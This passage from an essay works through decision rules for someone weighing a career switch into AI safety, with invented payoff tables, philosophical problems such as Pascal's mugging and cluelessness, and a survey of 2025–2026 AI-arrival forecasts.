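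In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) proposed judging each option by the lowest expected value that any probability in the set gives it. This rule accounts for the preference for betting on the known urn in Ellsberg's example. If the unknown urn might contain no red balls or no black balls, the lowest expected value of betting on either color is zero, while either bet on the known urn has an expected value of $50.

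They proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses as if following this rule. One condition is that hedging between equally good options is never worse than choosing one of them. If somebody thinks that betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn are equally good, then tossing a coin to decide which bet to make must be at least as good as either. Tossing the coin is appealing because it gives exactly a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

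For the engineer, changing careers is worth 0.65 if the forecaster's estimate of 0.4 per cent is right, and this is its lowest value. Staying is worth 1, so under this rule she should stay.

Savage discussed a different rule, minimising the largest regret. Regret means how much worse an option is than the best one available at the same probability. If she stays and 25 per cent is right, she misses an option worth 2.13 and her regret is 1.13. If she changes and 0.4 per cent is right, her regret is 0.35, so under this rule she should change.

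| Option | Value at p = 0.4% | Value at p = 25% | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.13 |
| Change | 0.65 | 2.13 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Both answers depend entirely on the most extreme advisers. If the safety researcher had said 11 per cent instead of 25, the largest regret from staying would be 0.29 and she should stay under either rule. Asking one more person who was more worried could then reverse the answer under the regret rule. Under the worst-case rule, the forecaster's figure would decide the matter even if twenty other people had said 25 per cent.

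The worst-case rule has a further problem. These payoffs measure only what the engineer contributes. Suppose she also counts how badly off the world is if the combined claim is true, and takes 100 off both options in that case. At 25 per cent, staying is now worth 1 − 25 = −24 and changing is worth 2.13 − 25, or about −22.9. Since 25 per cent is now the worst probability for both options, the rule now favours changing instead of staying, although her effect on the world is the same. Her regrets and her break-even probability don't change, because the same amount comes off both options. So before she uses the rule, she has to decide what she wants to be cautious about. The rule favours staying if her concern is wasting her own working life, and changing if it is the world facing a real danger with too few people working on it.

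Ellsberg's own rule is less extreme. It takes a weighted average of an option's value on the best estimate and its lowest value, with more weight on the best estimate the more the person trusts it. Suppose the engineer's best estimate is 10 per cent. If she gives it a weight of 0.5, changing scores 0.94 and she should stay. If she gives it 0.75, changing scores 1.09 and she should change. Changing becomes the better option at a weight of about 0.6.

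A follower of Savage would object that she is counting the bad possibilities twice, since she already allowed for the forecaster's scepticism when she calculated the 10 per cent. Ellsberg imagined a cautious person replying that they would back their best judgement "if we were betting with pennies", but when the stakes are important they also want to know how much they might lose. He counted himself among such people, and claimed only that they are not obviously irrational.

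He also noticed that such a rule tends to favour whatever a person already does, because the results of a familiar activity seem well known. He warned that this confidence may be self-deceptive. The engineer has been treating her present job as worth exactly 1, but the company could lose its hospital contracts, or AI systems could take over most of its programming.

### Options that do tolerably well everywhere

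Each of the two options she has compared so far does badly at some probabilities in the range. Policy analysts who face this problem often look for a better option instead of a better rule for choosing.

Lempert and Popper trace robust decision making to RAND, an American research institute, in the early 1990s. They were working on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies, where nobody could supply trustworthy probabilities. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes ask which actions today are consistent with long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. An analyst proposes a plan, uses a computer to test it against a vast range of plausible futures, and looks for those in which it fails. The analyst then changes the plan to cope with those failures and tests it again. Lempert (2015) describes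 the goal as finding robust strategies rather than optimal ones, and adapting them as information arrives.

The engineer can do a small version of this on paper. Changing career fails if p is low, and staying fails if p is high, so she looks for options in between and finds these:

- She could work four days a week at the records company and one for a safety organisation. If the fifth day does a fifth as much good as the full post, this is worth 0.8 + 4p.
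- She could stay and donate part of her salary to safety organisations, which she values at 1 + 2p.
- She could take a policy job in her own field, such as writing a health regulator's security rules for hospital software that uses AI. Patients would benefit even if the combined claim were false, so she values it at 0.85 + 3p.

| Option | p = 0.4% | p = 10% | p = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
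| Change career | 0.65 | 1.23 | 2.13 |
| One day a week | 0.82 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| Stay and donate | 1.01 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| Policy job in health | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.60 |

Suppose she decides she must do at least 80 per cent of the good she does now whatever happens, and wants to do at least 150 per cent if the safety researcher is right. Changing career fails the first requirement, staying fails the second, and the other three options meet both. If 10 per cent is the right probability, the expected value of each of those three is at most 0.08 lower than that of changing career.

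She should be suspicious of how well these options do, because the results depend on numbers that are easy to overestimate. A day a week may be worth much less than a fifth of a full post if half of it goes on meetings and catching up. The donation seems to cost nothing only because the table leaves out her own spending. She could also have given the money to another charity, and if that would have been worth 0.1 whatever happens with AI, giving to safety organisations is better only when p is above 5 per cent.

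The policy job would let her use what she already knows about hospitals. When 80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on AI, a commenter objected that if transformative AI was near, people who had spent their careers on nuclear risks or pandemics would be badly needed in their own fields, whether or not they believed it was near. The organisation largely agreed that such work was valuable, and it had said in the announcement that not everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI.

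A robust plan can also include a way to change course. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy with a safety valve, which ensures that emissions fall but limits the cost. Similarly, the engineer might start with one day a week, move to full-time work if the organisation offers her a permanent post, and stop if she has spent more than an agreed part of her savings.

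*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) discusses the worry that choosing an option because it does well enough in many futures may seem sensible only because people are quietly assuming how likely those futures are. One common measure of robustness, listed in *Adopting robust decision-making to forest management under climate change*, is the share of scenarios in which an option meets its requirements. If the engineer tests every whole percentage from 1 to 25, changing career beats staying in 19 of 25 cases. If she instead tests 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 3.2, 6.4 and 12.8 per cent, doubling each time, changing wins in only two of six. Both lists seem to cover the range fairly, but the measure counts every probability on a list equally, so the first list gives much more weight to high probabilities.

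This is a reason not to count scenarios, but she can still use the table to see where each option fails. If an option fails only when the probability is below 1 per cent, she can ask how seriously she takes figures that low, which is easier than choosing a single probability.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

The threshold of 6 per cent depends on valuing the safety post at 20. Someone who cares about everyone who might live over the next million years could value it at 20 million. The break-even probability would then be about 1 in 16 million, and even the forecaster's 0.4 per cent would be more than enough. Critics object that, if the stakes are large enough, this reasoning can justify giving up a career for almost any story.

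Pascal's wager has this structure, since even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Banning infinite values isn't enough to avoid the problem, as Bostrom (2009) shows in *Pascal's mugging* with an example that uses only finite numbers. An unarmed mugger offers to repay Pascal with magic if he hands over his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the man has magic powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The promise is worth 100 days on average, and the money in the wallet is worth one, so Pascal hands it over.

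Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented the problem, admitted in *Pascal's Mugging* that he had no satisfactory solution. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* is closer to the engineer's choice because its mugger doesn't rely on magic. He wants a free pint, and argues from plausible facts about humanity's long future and the tiny chance that everyday actions affect it.

One reply is that a promise becomes less believable as it grows. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that Bostrom's Pascal accepts this early in the conversation, when he says there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back 100 livres but a much lower chance of getting 20,000. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise rises, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. Another reply is that some other stranger might be just as likely to reward Pascal for keeping his wallet, so the two possibilities cancel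 out. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected value.

Some philosophers would ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed treating anything below 1 in 10,000 as impossible, because a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying on a given day and doesn't worry about it. But small risks add up. Suppose a seat belt has a 1 in 10 million chance of saving a driver's life on any one trip. A driver who ignores such chances will never wear one, although over 50,000 trips wearing one would have about a 1 in 200 chance of saving her life.

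Refusing to gamble on small probabilities has another problem, which Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe. Suppose someone can trade a guaranteed prize for a 99 per cent chance of one ten times as good, then trade that for 99 per cent of that chance at one ten times better still, and so on. Each trade looks attractive, but after 1,000 of them she has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of an unimaginably large prize and will almost certainly get nothing. To avoid this, she has to either refuse a trade that offers ten times as much for a slightly smaller chance, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Philosophers don't agree on which of these conclusions is least bad.

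The engineer's p of 10 per cent is far higher than the mugger's 1 in 10 quadrillion. But the chance that she personally prevents a catastrophe is far smaller than p, and the figure of 20 does not show it.

She can work out how small a reduction in extinction risk she is assuming. If ten years of her records work saves four lives, a post worth 20 times as much saves 80. With about 8 billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million also saves 80 lives on average. So if she counts only people alive now, she is assuming that her work in the post would reduce the chance by that much if the combined claim is true. Since the claim has only a 10 per cent chance of being true, the overall reduction is 1 in a billion.

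Defenders of such work reply that people act on chances like this all the time. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares the work with voting. In a close election with 10 million voters, one vote might have a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result. If the better government would be worth £100 to each of 50 million residents, or £5 billion in total, the vote is worth £500 on average, and few people would call voting for that reason a case of Pascal's mugging.

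Safety engineering is similar. An inspector who halves a nuclear reactor's yearly chance of a meltdown, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000, will almost certainly retire without having prevented one, and nobody thinks she wasted her career. Also, if everyone in a group ignores small chances, the group can neglect a larger one. If 10,000 people could each lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million, and each decided that this was too little to bother with, together they would give up a reduction of 1 in 10,000.

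The comparison works for the size of the probability but less well for the evidence behind it. People can estimate the chance of a tied election from past results, and the chance of a reactor accident from failure records for pumps and valves. The engineer has no such records for AI, and she got her 1 in 100 million by working backwards from a payoff she had made up.

Still, she can check whether she is in Pascal's position by doing the calculation twice, first counting only people alive today and then including future generations. If changing career comes out ahead both times, she isn't relying on astronomical stakes. If it comes out ahead only when she includes trillions of future people, a slight error in a tiny probability could reverse the answer, and she should hesitate before giving up a good job. She should also notice who supplies the large numbers, because Bostrom's mugger raised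 his offer until the calculation favoured him, and a fundraiser could do the same.

### Whether the work helps or harms

The calculation assumes that a useful post does no harm. Nielsen objects that alignment work inside AI companies makes dangerous systems easier to sell. He compares this work to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb explodes, since nobody would build bombs that went off at random.

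Nielsen also doubts that the benefits would last, because other people can remove a system's safeguards or use the same ideas to build a system without them. He compares an elaborate safety scheme to a soup with 123 ingredients that becomes poisonous if any quantity is slightly wrong. Many groups are building AI systems, and some of them will have a different idea of what counts as harmful.

This leads to what Nielsen calls the alignment dilemma. Someone who takes the danger seriously could do practical alignment work, because nobody is likely to build safe systems without it, or refuse because it would speed up the development of dangerous ones. Working on pure theory would avoid some of the harm, but Nielsen thinks researchers fool themselves more easily when they have no real system to test their ideas on. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of reinforcement learning from human feedback, has argued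 in an essay that his work sped up AI only slightly, partly because companies could have got much of the commercial benefit by other methods. Nielsen admires the essay's honesty but thinks Christiano only partly faces up to his work's effect on AI progress.

People who want to reduce the risk disagree in the same way about taking jobs at the companies that build the most capable systems. Supporters say that safety researchers need access to the newest models, and that a company without cautious staff would take more risks. Opponents answer that even cautious staff help the company compete, and that people with valuable shares in it may find reasons not to object. In its 2025 announcement, 80,000 Hours gave working at an AI company as an example of a role where a person can do a lot of accidental harm.

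The engineer can include this doubt in her calculation. Suppose that, if the combined claim is true, the post has a 60 per cent chance of doing 20 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 20 units of harm. On average it would do 12 − 8 = 4 units of good. Changing career is then worth only 1.2p + 0.63, and the break-even probability rises to about 31 per cent.

| Chance that the post does equal harm | Average value if the combined claim is true | Break-even probability |
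|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 6.2% |
| 10% | 16 | 7.7% |
| 20% | 12 | 10.3% |
| 40% | 4 | 30.8% |
| 50% | 0 | None |

At 40 per cent the threshold is above all three advisers' estimates, so she should stay whichever adviser is right and whichever of the rules considered so far she uses. If p is 10 per cent, she can accept a chance of harm of up to about 19 per cent. Her decision may therefore depend more on her opinion of one particular job than on another year of reading about superintelligence.

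She has to be careful not to count the same doubt twice. The combined claim includes the idea that more people working on the problem would lower the risk, so p already reflects any suspicion that the whole field is useless or harmful. The chance of harm in the table should cover only harm specific to this post.

### Clueless about the consequences

Choosing between 10 and 40 per cent would be easier if there were a way to measure the chance of harm. In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves explains why there may be no way to do this for some choices.

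Every action has consequences that nobody can foresee. Somebody who helps an old lady across the road delays a few other people by seconds, which may change which children they later conceive, and one of those children's descendants might become a murderous dictator. But leaving her on the kerb could have the same result in the same way. Greaves argues that people should consider the two possibilities equally likely, so they cancel out in the expected value, and the helper can decide based on the effects she can foresee. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless.

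Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are real reasons to think that each option's less obvious effects will be much better than the other's, and no clear way to weigh those reasons. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Its evaluators count the young children it saves. Saving them also changes the size of the population, which might matter more than the nets' direct benefit, and there are reasonable arguments that this change is good and that it is bad.

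Nielsen's dilemma has the same form. A better-behaved AI system may be safer, but it may also attract investors who fund a more dangerous successor. Unlike the stories about the old lady, these considerations aren't symmetrical. So the engineer can't set the chance of harm at 50 per cent just because she doesn't know it, any more than she could assume that an unfamiliar medicine has an even chance of killing the patient.

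Greaves explores whether a person in this position should hold a range of credences. Suppose the engineer's p is 10 per cent and she puts the chance of harm anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent. Changing career is then worth between 1.11 and 0.75, so it is better than staying on some of her credences and worse on others. One principle that Greaves considers permits both choices, a stricter one permits neither, and a third makes it indeterminate whether either is permissible. Greaves thinks the third best explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable. But Greaves is tentative about this, and says the right answer may be that people should settle on a single number and use it.

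She reports that this kind of doubt leads many donors to hedge, giving a significant sum but much less than they otherwise would. The engineer's day a week would be a similar compromise.

But cluelessness is no argument for staying, because the patients whom her records software saves will also have children, spend money and vote, with effects she can't foresee. Greaves notes that choosing a degree, accepting a job and deciding whether to have children all involve competing reasons that nobody knows how to weigh, yet most people decide without much distress. She concludes that would-be altruists may be giving the feeling of cluelessness too much weight, or that the feeling has another source. The engineer could look for a new job where the reasons conflict less, such as helping hospitals to detect engineered epidemics.

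### Who would otherwise fill the post

If the safety organisation doesn't hire the engineer, it may hire someone else. She should then count only the difference she makes.

Suppose the next-best candidate would do 15 units of good in the post and she would do 20. By taking it she adds only 5, and her break-even probability rises from 6 to about 25 per cent. But the rejected candidate may find another safety post that would otherwise stay empty. If he has a 50 per cent chance of finding one and would do 15 units of good there, that adds 7.5 on average. Her decision is then worth 12.5 in total, and her break-even probability falls to about 10 per cent.

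The records company would also replace her, and the new programmer might do three-quarters as much good. If she allows for a replacement in the safety post but not in her present job, she biases the comparison towards staying. If each replacement would do three-quarters as much good as she does, her contribution in each job falls to a quarter of the original estimate, and the threshold is still 6 per cent.

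People sometimes use replaceability to defend taking a job that may be harmful, arguing that someone less scrupulous would otherwise take it. That can be true, but a replacement might also do most of the good the job allows. An engineer who discounts only the harm will find almost any job worth taking.

Some employers would find her much harder to replace than others. METR's long list of unstaffed projects suggests that some useful work isn't getting done, while a well-known AI company may have hundreds of qualified applicants for one post. She can ask the safety organisation whether it would leave the post empty if she turned it down, and how the next candidate compares. She can ask her manager how long it took to fill the last vacancy on her team. If the post would stay empty and the records company could easily find someone three-quarters as good as her, the break-even probability falls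 to about 1.5 per cent, and she should change career on either average. If the safety organisation has the strong second candidate, who has no other safety job to go to, and the records company couldn't replace her, the break-even probability is about 25 per cent, and she should stay on either average.

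## How the arrival date changes the choice

The engineer valued the safety post at 20, assuming she would have time to do the work. Finding the post, learning the job and finishing something other people can use might take five years. If transformative AI arrives before then, she will have given up her old job without reducing the danger.

Suppose there is a one in five chance of early arrival. The post is then worth 16 on average instead of 20, and her break-even probability rises from about 6 to 8 per cent. If the chance is one in two, the post is worth 10 and the break-even probability is about 12 per cent. So with p at 10 per cent, she should change career in the first case and stay in the second. The second case is close, though, because if early arrival would also end her records work after five years, staying is worth less and the break-even probability falls back to about 10 per cent.

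She therefore needs a timeline, which is a person's probability distribution over the date transformative AI arrives. She couldn't work out how likely she is to be too late from a single predicted year.

### What forecasters expect

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario with four colleagues, publishes his full probability distribution for when advanced AI will arrive. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, reproduces the one he held earlier in 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 per cent chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030. His 80 per cent interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the distribution, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

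The most likely year comes before the median because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. Many readers of *AI 2027* missed this, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later.

Other forecasts are hard to compare with Kokotajlo's because they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
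|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038 |

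The Institute's experts also give an 80 per cent chance that most of them will agree by 2100 that such AI exists. Combined with their median date of 2050, this implies roughly a 40 per cent chance that most will agree by 2050.

Leaders of AI companies have generally given earlier dates. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said it would almost certainly come by 2030. His colleague Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that AI research and development would be automated by the end of 2028, as Todd told Qureshi in May 2026. OpenAI's goal, which is not a forecast, is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

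In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog post from November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz lists other events that people may mean by a timeline, including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The engineer most needs to know that date, because her work has to have an effect before then, but none of the forecasts above is about it. It could come before or after AI visibly transforms the world.

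She also has to check what a forecast assumes. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as technically feasible. If she accepted a 60 per cent chance of some milestone in 2027 on that assumption, but saw a 30 per cent chance that governments or companies would slow development enough to prevent it, her own estimate would be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 per cent.

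### How the forecasts moved

The same few forecasters moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", a period when AI rapidly improves AI, had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the AI 2027 scenario came out in April 2025. Between then and November, his co-author Eli Lifland's median for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything moved from 2031 to 2035. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using to write software.

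A much bigger change followed in November 2026, after METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the Indian Express, METR's main finding was that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied a less than 4 per cent chance of this happening by November.

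They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By then, roughly, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. Kokotajlo previously gave this a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

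Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

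Ramez Naam reaches a very different conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, he finds that the tasks AI can complete in messy real work are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. The length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend implied. But METR's report is only about Anthropic, and Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because it has not released any of the same quality, so each could be right about the companies they cover.

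Mowshowitz takes a position between them. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than an early arrival would allow, or if it has no fallback for a late arrival.

### Why a timeline should be wide

Ord argues that when well-informed experts still disagree after years of argument, people should spread their probability over a range of arrival dates broad enough to take all the experts seriously, rather than adopt short or long timelines. Anyone confident in a narrow range has to assume that equally capable and informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong, yet such people turn out to be closer to the truth about half the time. The experts also draw on evidence and rules of thumb from different fields,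 which no single person is well placed to judge.

Many of the experts have wide distributions themselves. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, forecast when AI could replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but their distributions overlapped a good deal, and Ord thinks it would be reasonable to average the three. His own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years away.

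Ord wrote this before METR's report, and arrival in 2027 falls within the earliest tenth of his distribution. The engineer could combine his forecast with the newer ones instead of discarding it. Ord puts the chance of arrival within five years at about 20 per cent. If she gave equal weight to his forecast and one of 80 per cent, her figure would be 50 per cent. Equal weights may be wrong, since forecasters' track records differ, but she would need a very good reason to give either side almost no weight.

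Ord warns that a government minister who hears that experts find both early and late dates credible may feel free to believe whichever is more convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because the experts also find that credible. The engineer would make the same mistake if she assumed that AI would arrive in 2045 because she liked her job, or in 2028 because she was tired of it.

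The other mistake is to wait until the date becomes clear. Ord thinks this is very unlikely to happen until the events have begun, when only hurried and blunt responses will be possible. The engineer can sensibly wait six months for a particular study that might change her mind, but not for forecasters to agree, because they will probably still disagree when transformative AI arrives.

Ord instead recommends hedging, meaning doing somewhat more about early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. A research funder that thought early arrival had a 20 per cent chance might spend 35 per cent of its budget on preparing for it. Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge much more. He thinks people who already work on AI risk hedge heavily and may have gone further by betting on early arrival, though he admits it is hard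 to know what everyone is working on.

A later arrival also means a less familiar world. Ord suggests that by 2035 other companies might lead the field, China might be ahead in making chips, and high unemployment might have changed what voters want from AI policy. He would therefore put less effort into plans that depend on the people and companies now in charge. He would also avoid statements that will look foolish if nothing dramatic has happened by then. For the engineer, knowing how to investigate failures in hospital AI would probably stay useful longer than detailed knowledge of one company's current models.

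### Slow projects that can still pay

Ord lists activities that take years to produce results but can then do a great deal of good, including making a major career change. Others include founding a research field or an organisation, building a movement, writing a book, doing foundational research, completing a PhD, training students and rising through a large organisation or government.

His own example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. On his timeline there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the book keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He once thought there was no time to write another book, and now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. Even if the chance of being too late were 50 per cent, a book more than twice as valuable as his next-best project would still be worth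 writing, at least if the other project were sure to finish in time.

Another reason to prefer work that pays off soon is that fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, so each may matter more. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

### Leverage

The leverage of an effort is how much good it does if transformative AI arrives at a particular time. A person who thinks late arrival is more likely can still choose to prepare for early arrival, if that work would have enough leverage. If early arrival has a 20 per cent chance, late arrival is four times as likely, so preparing for early arrival is the better choice only if it would do more than four times as much good in the early case as the alternative would do in the late case.

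The case for concentrating on early arrival is that there would be little time, few people working on the problem, and less preparation by governments. The danger may also be greater, because faster progress would give people less chance to notice and correct mistakes. Someone who prepares for arrival in 2028 can usually turn to something else if it doesn't happen then, but someone who plans for a later date can't go back and prepare if it does.

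*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a Forethought research note from January 2026, accepts much of this but argues that it leaves out the advantages of a later arrival. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. With a later date, money and staff have more time to grow, and researchers understand the problem better. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, which would multiply its resources by between 2 and 6 from 2027 to 2035. Some slow work, such as building up AI safety research in China, also has to start long before anyone needs it, which is a reason not to postpone it.

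The note adds that the value of a future without an AI takeover may depend on when automation arrives, which it says people have neglected. The benefit of preventing a takeover is the reduction in its probability multiplied by that value. One of the note's two authors estimated that such a future would be 29 per cent better if automation came in 2035 instead of 2027, and the other estimated 54 per cent. On the second estimate, reducing the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as reducing it by about 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

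Their main reason was that a sudden arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Both rated 2045 below 2035, mostly because they expect authoritarian governments such as China's to have more influence by 2045. They have little confidence in the numbers and say that a slightly different model, or estimating on another day, could have put 2027 first.

Forethought concludes that researchers and policymakers who already know the field should probably focus on early arrival dates, because they can start at once and money can't quickly replace them. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, when more projects could use large sums. People trying to improve how the future goes if there is no takeover should tentatively plan for even later dates. The engineer doesn't yet belong to any of these groups. If she needs five years to become useful, the advice to experienced researchers doesn't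 apply to her, but it might if a safety organisation could use her programming skills next month.

### A student's calculation

A first-year student is considering leaving university now to work on AI safety. He guesses that leaving would do 5 units of good if transformative AI arrives early and 2 if it arrives later, since he would have little training. He guesses that continuing to study would do no good if it arrives early and 50 units if it arrives later.

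If he thinks the two cases equally likely, sprinting is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5, and studying is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25. To find how confident in early arrival he would have to be before sprinting became the better choice, call that probability q. The options are equal when:

5q + 2(1 − q) = 50(1 − q)

This gives q = 48 ÷ 53, or about 91 per cent. Hardly anyone could defend that much confidence about the date, so he seems to have a strong case for staying.

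But the case depends on the 50, which he made up.

| Good done by studying if arrival is later | Value of studying at even odds | Sprinting is better above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 91% |
| 25 | 12.5 | 82% |
| 10 | 5 | 62% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 38% |

If studying would do only 10 units of good, he should leave once he is more than about 62 per cent confident in early arrival. Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI that automates all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at up to 65 per cent, and the chance that it arrives before he graduates can only be higher. So two students who accept the same forecast could reasonably make opposite choices if they guess differently about their own careers.

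Todd's interview with 80,000 Hours offers some support for a large figure. He says that someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential government post may be 10 or 100 times more able to help than a new graduate. But that official succeeded, and the student might not. Suppose the student has a one in five chance of reaching a position where he would do 50 units of good, and would do 2 units if he didn't reach it. Studying is then worth 11.6 units if arrival is later, and the threshold falls to about 66 per cent. "Later" would also have to mean late enough for him to reach that position, since in six years he would still be in a junior job.

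He should ask people who finished similar degrees about ten years ago what they do now. Their answers would improve his estimate of the 50 more than another forecast would. He could also ask whether the university would hold his place for a year, as some do. If it would, he would lose much less by sprinting than by giving up the degree, and he has to include that option in his calculation.

### Three scenarios and three careers

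Todd plans around three scenarios. In the short one, AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and more general AI follows between about 2028 and 2030. In the medium one, bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay that automation until the early 2030s. In the long one, current methods stop improving and more computing power becomes too expensive, so progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

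Todd argues that a person's ability to help usually rises with experience, while their leverage falls as more people take up the problem. He says the best year to aim for is where the two curves cross, though strictly it is the year when ability multiplied by leverage and by the probability of arrival that year is largest. He thinks this usually means younger people should aim for the medium scenario, while established people, who have less to gain from more experience, can concentrate on the short one.

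The table below applies this to the student, the engineer and a senior official in a technology ministry. All the numbers are invented. The short scenario has a 30 per cent chance and a leverage of 4, the medium one a 40 per cent chance and a leverage of 2, and the plateau a 30 per cent chance and a leverage of 1. The first number in each cell is how able the person would be to help by then.

| Person | Short | Medium | Plateau |
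|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 1 × 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 5 × 2 × 0.4 = 4.0 | 12 × 1 × 0.3 = 3.6 |
| Engineer | 4 × 4 × 0.3 = 4.8 | 7 × 2 × 0.4 = 5.6 | 9 × 1 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Official | 20 × 4 × 0.3 = 24.0 | 22 × 2 × 0.4 = 17.6 | 20 × 1 × 0.3 = 6.0 |

The student should prepare for the medium scenario, and probably stay at university. The official should prepare for the short one, perhaps by drafting emergency powers now instead of taking two years out for a master's degree. The engineer's two highest figures are close, so she might look for a job she could start within months that would also teach her something useful for the 2030s.

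Suppose METR's report persuades all three to raise the probability of the short scenario to 50 per cent and lower the others to 30 and 20. The student's figures become 2.0, 3.0 and 2.4, so he should still aim for the medium scenario. The official should still aim for the short one. The engineer's figures become 8.0, 4.2 and 1.8, so she should now prefer work that produces results quickly. On these numbers, she is the only one of the three with much reason to follow the forecasts closely.

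### Leaving some dates to other people

A broad timeline doesn't require each person to prepare for every date. Ord applies it above all to the whole portfolio of work, meaning everything people are doing to make the arrival of AI go well. If the official and the student each divided their time equally between the short and medium scenarios, their total, using the table's figures, would be 23.4. If the official took the short scenario and the student the medium one, the total would be 28, and somebody would still be preparing for each.

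This works only if other people cover the rest. If everyone reads the same alarming report and starts preparing for 2028, each newcomer adds less to that work, and nobody trains the staff safety organisations would need in 2035. In the original table, this crowding might reduce the leverage of the short scenario from 4 to 3. The engineer's figure for that scenario would then fall from 4.8 to 3.6, well below the 5.6 for the medium one. She can ask two or three funders which dates most of their applicants have in mind, and which useful projects nobody has proposed because they would take too long.

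She should specialise in one scenario if she is much better suited to it than to the others, other people are preparing for those, and she could recover if her scenario didn't happen. But their work can't protect her finances. She could spend all her working hours preparing for the possibility that transformative AI arrives in 2028, but she should keep paying into her pension.

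## Testing the new work and deciding in advance when to stop

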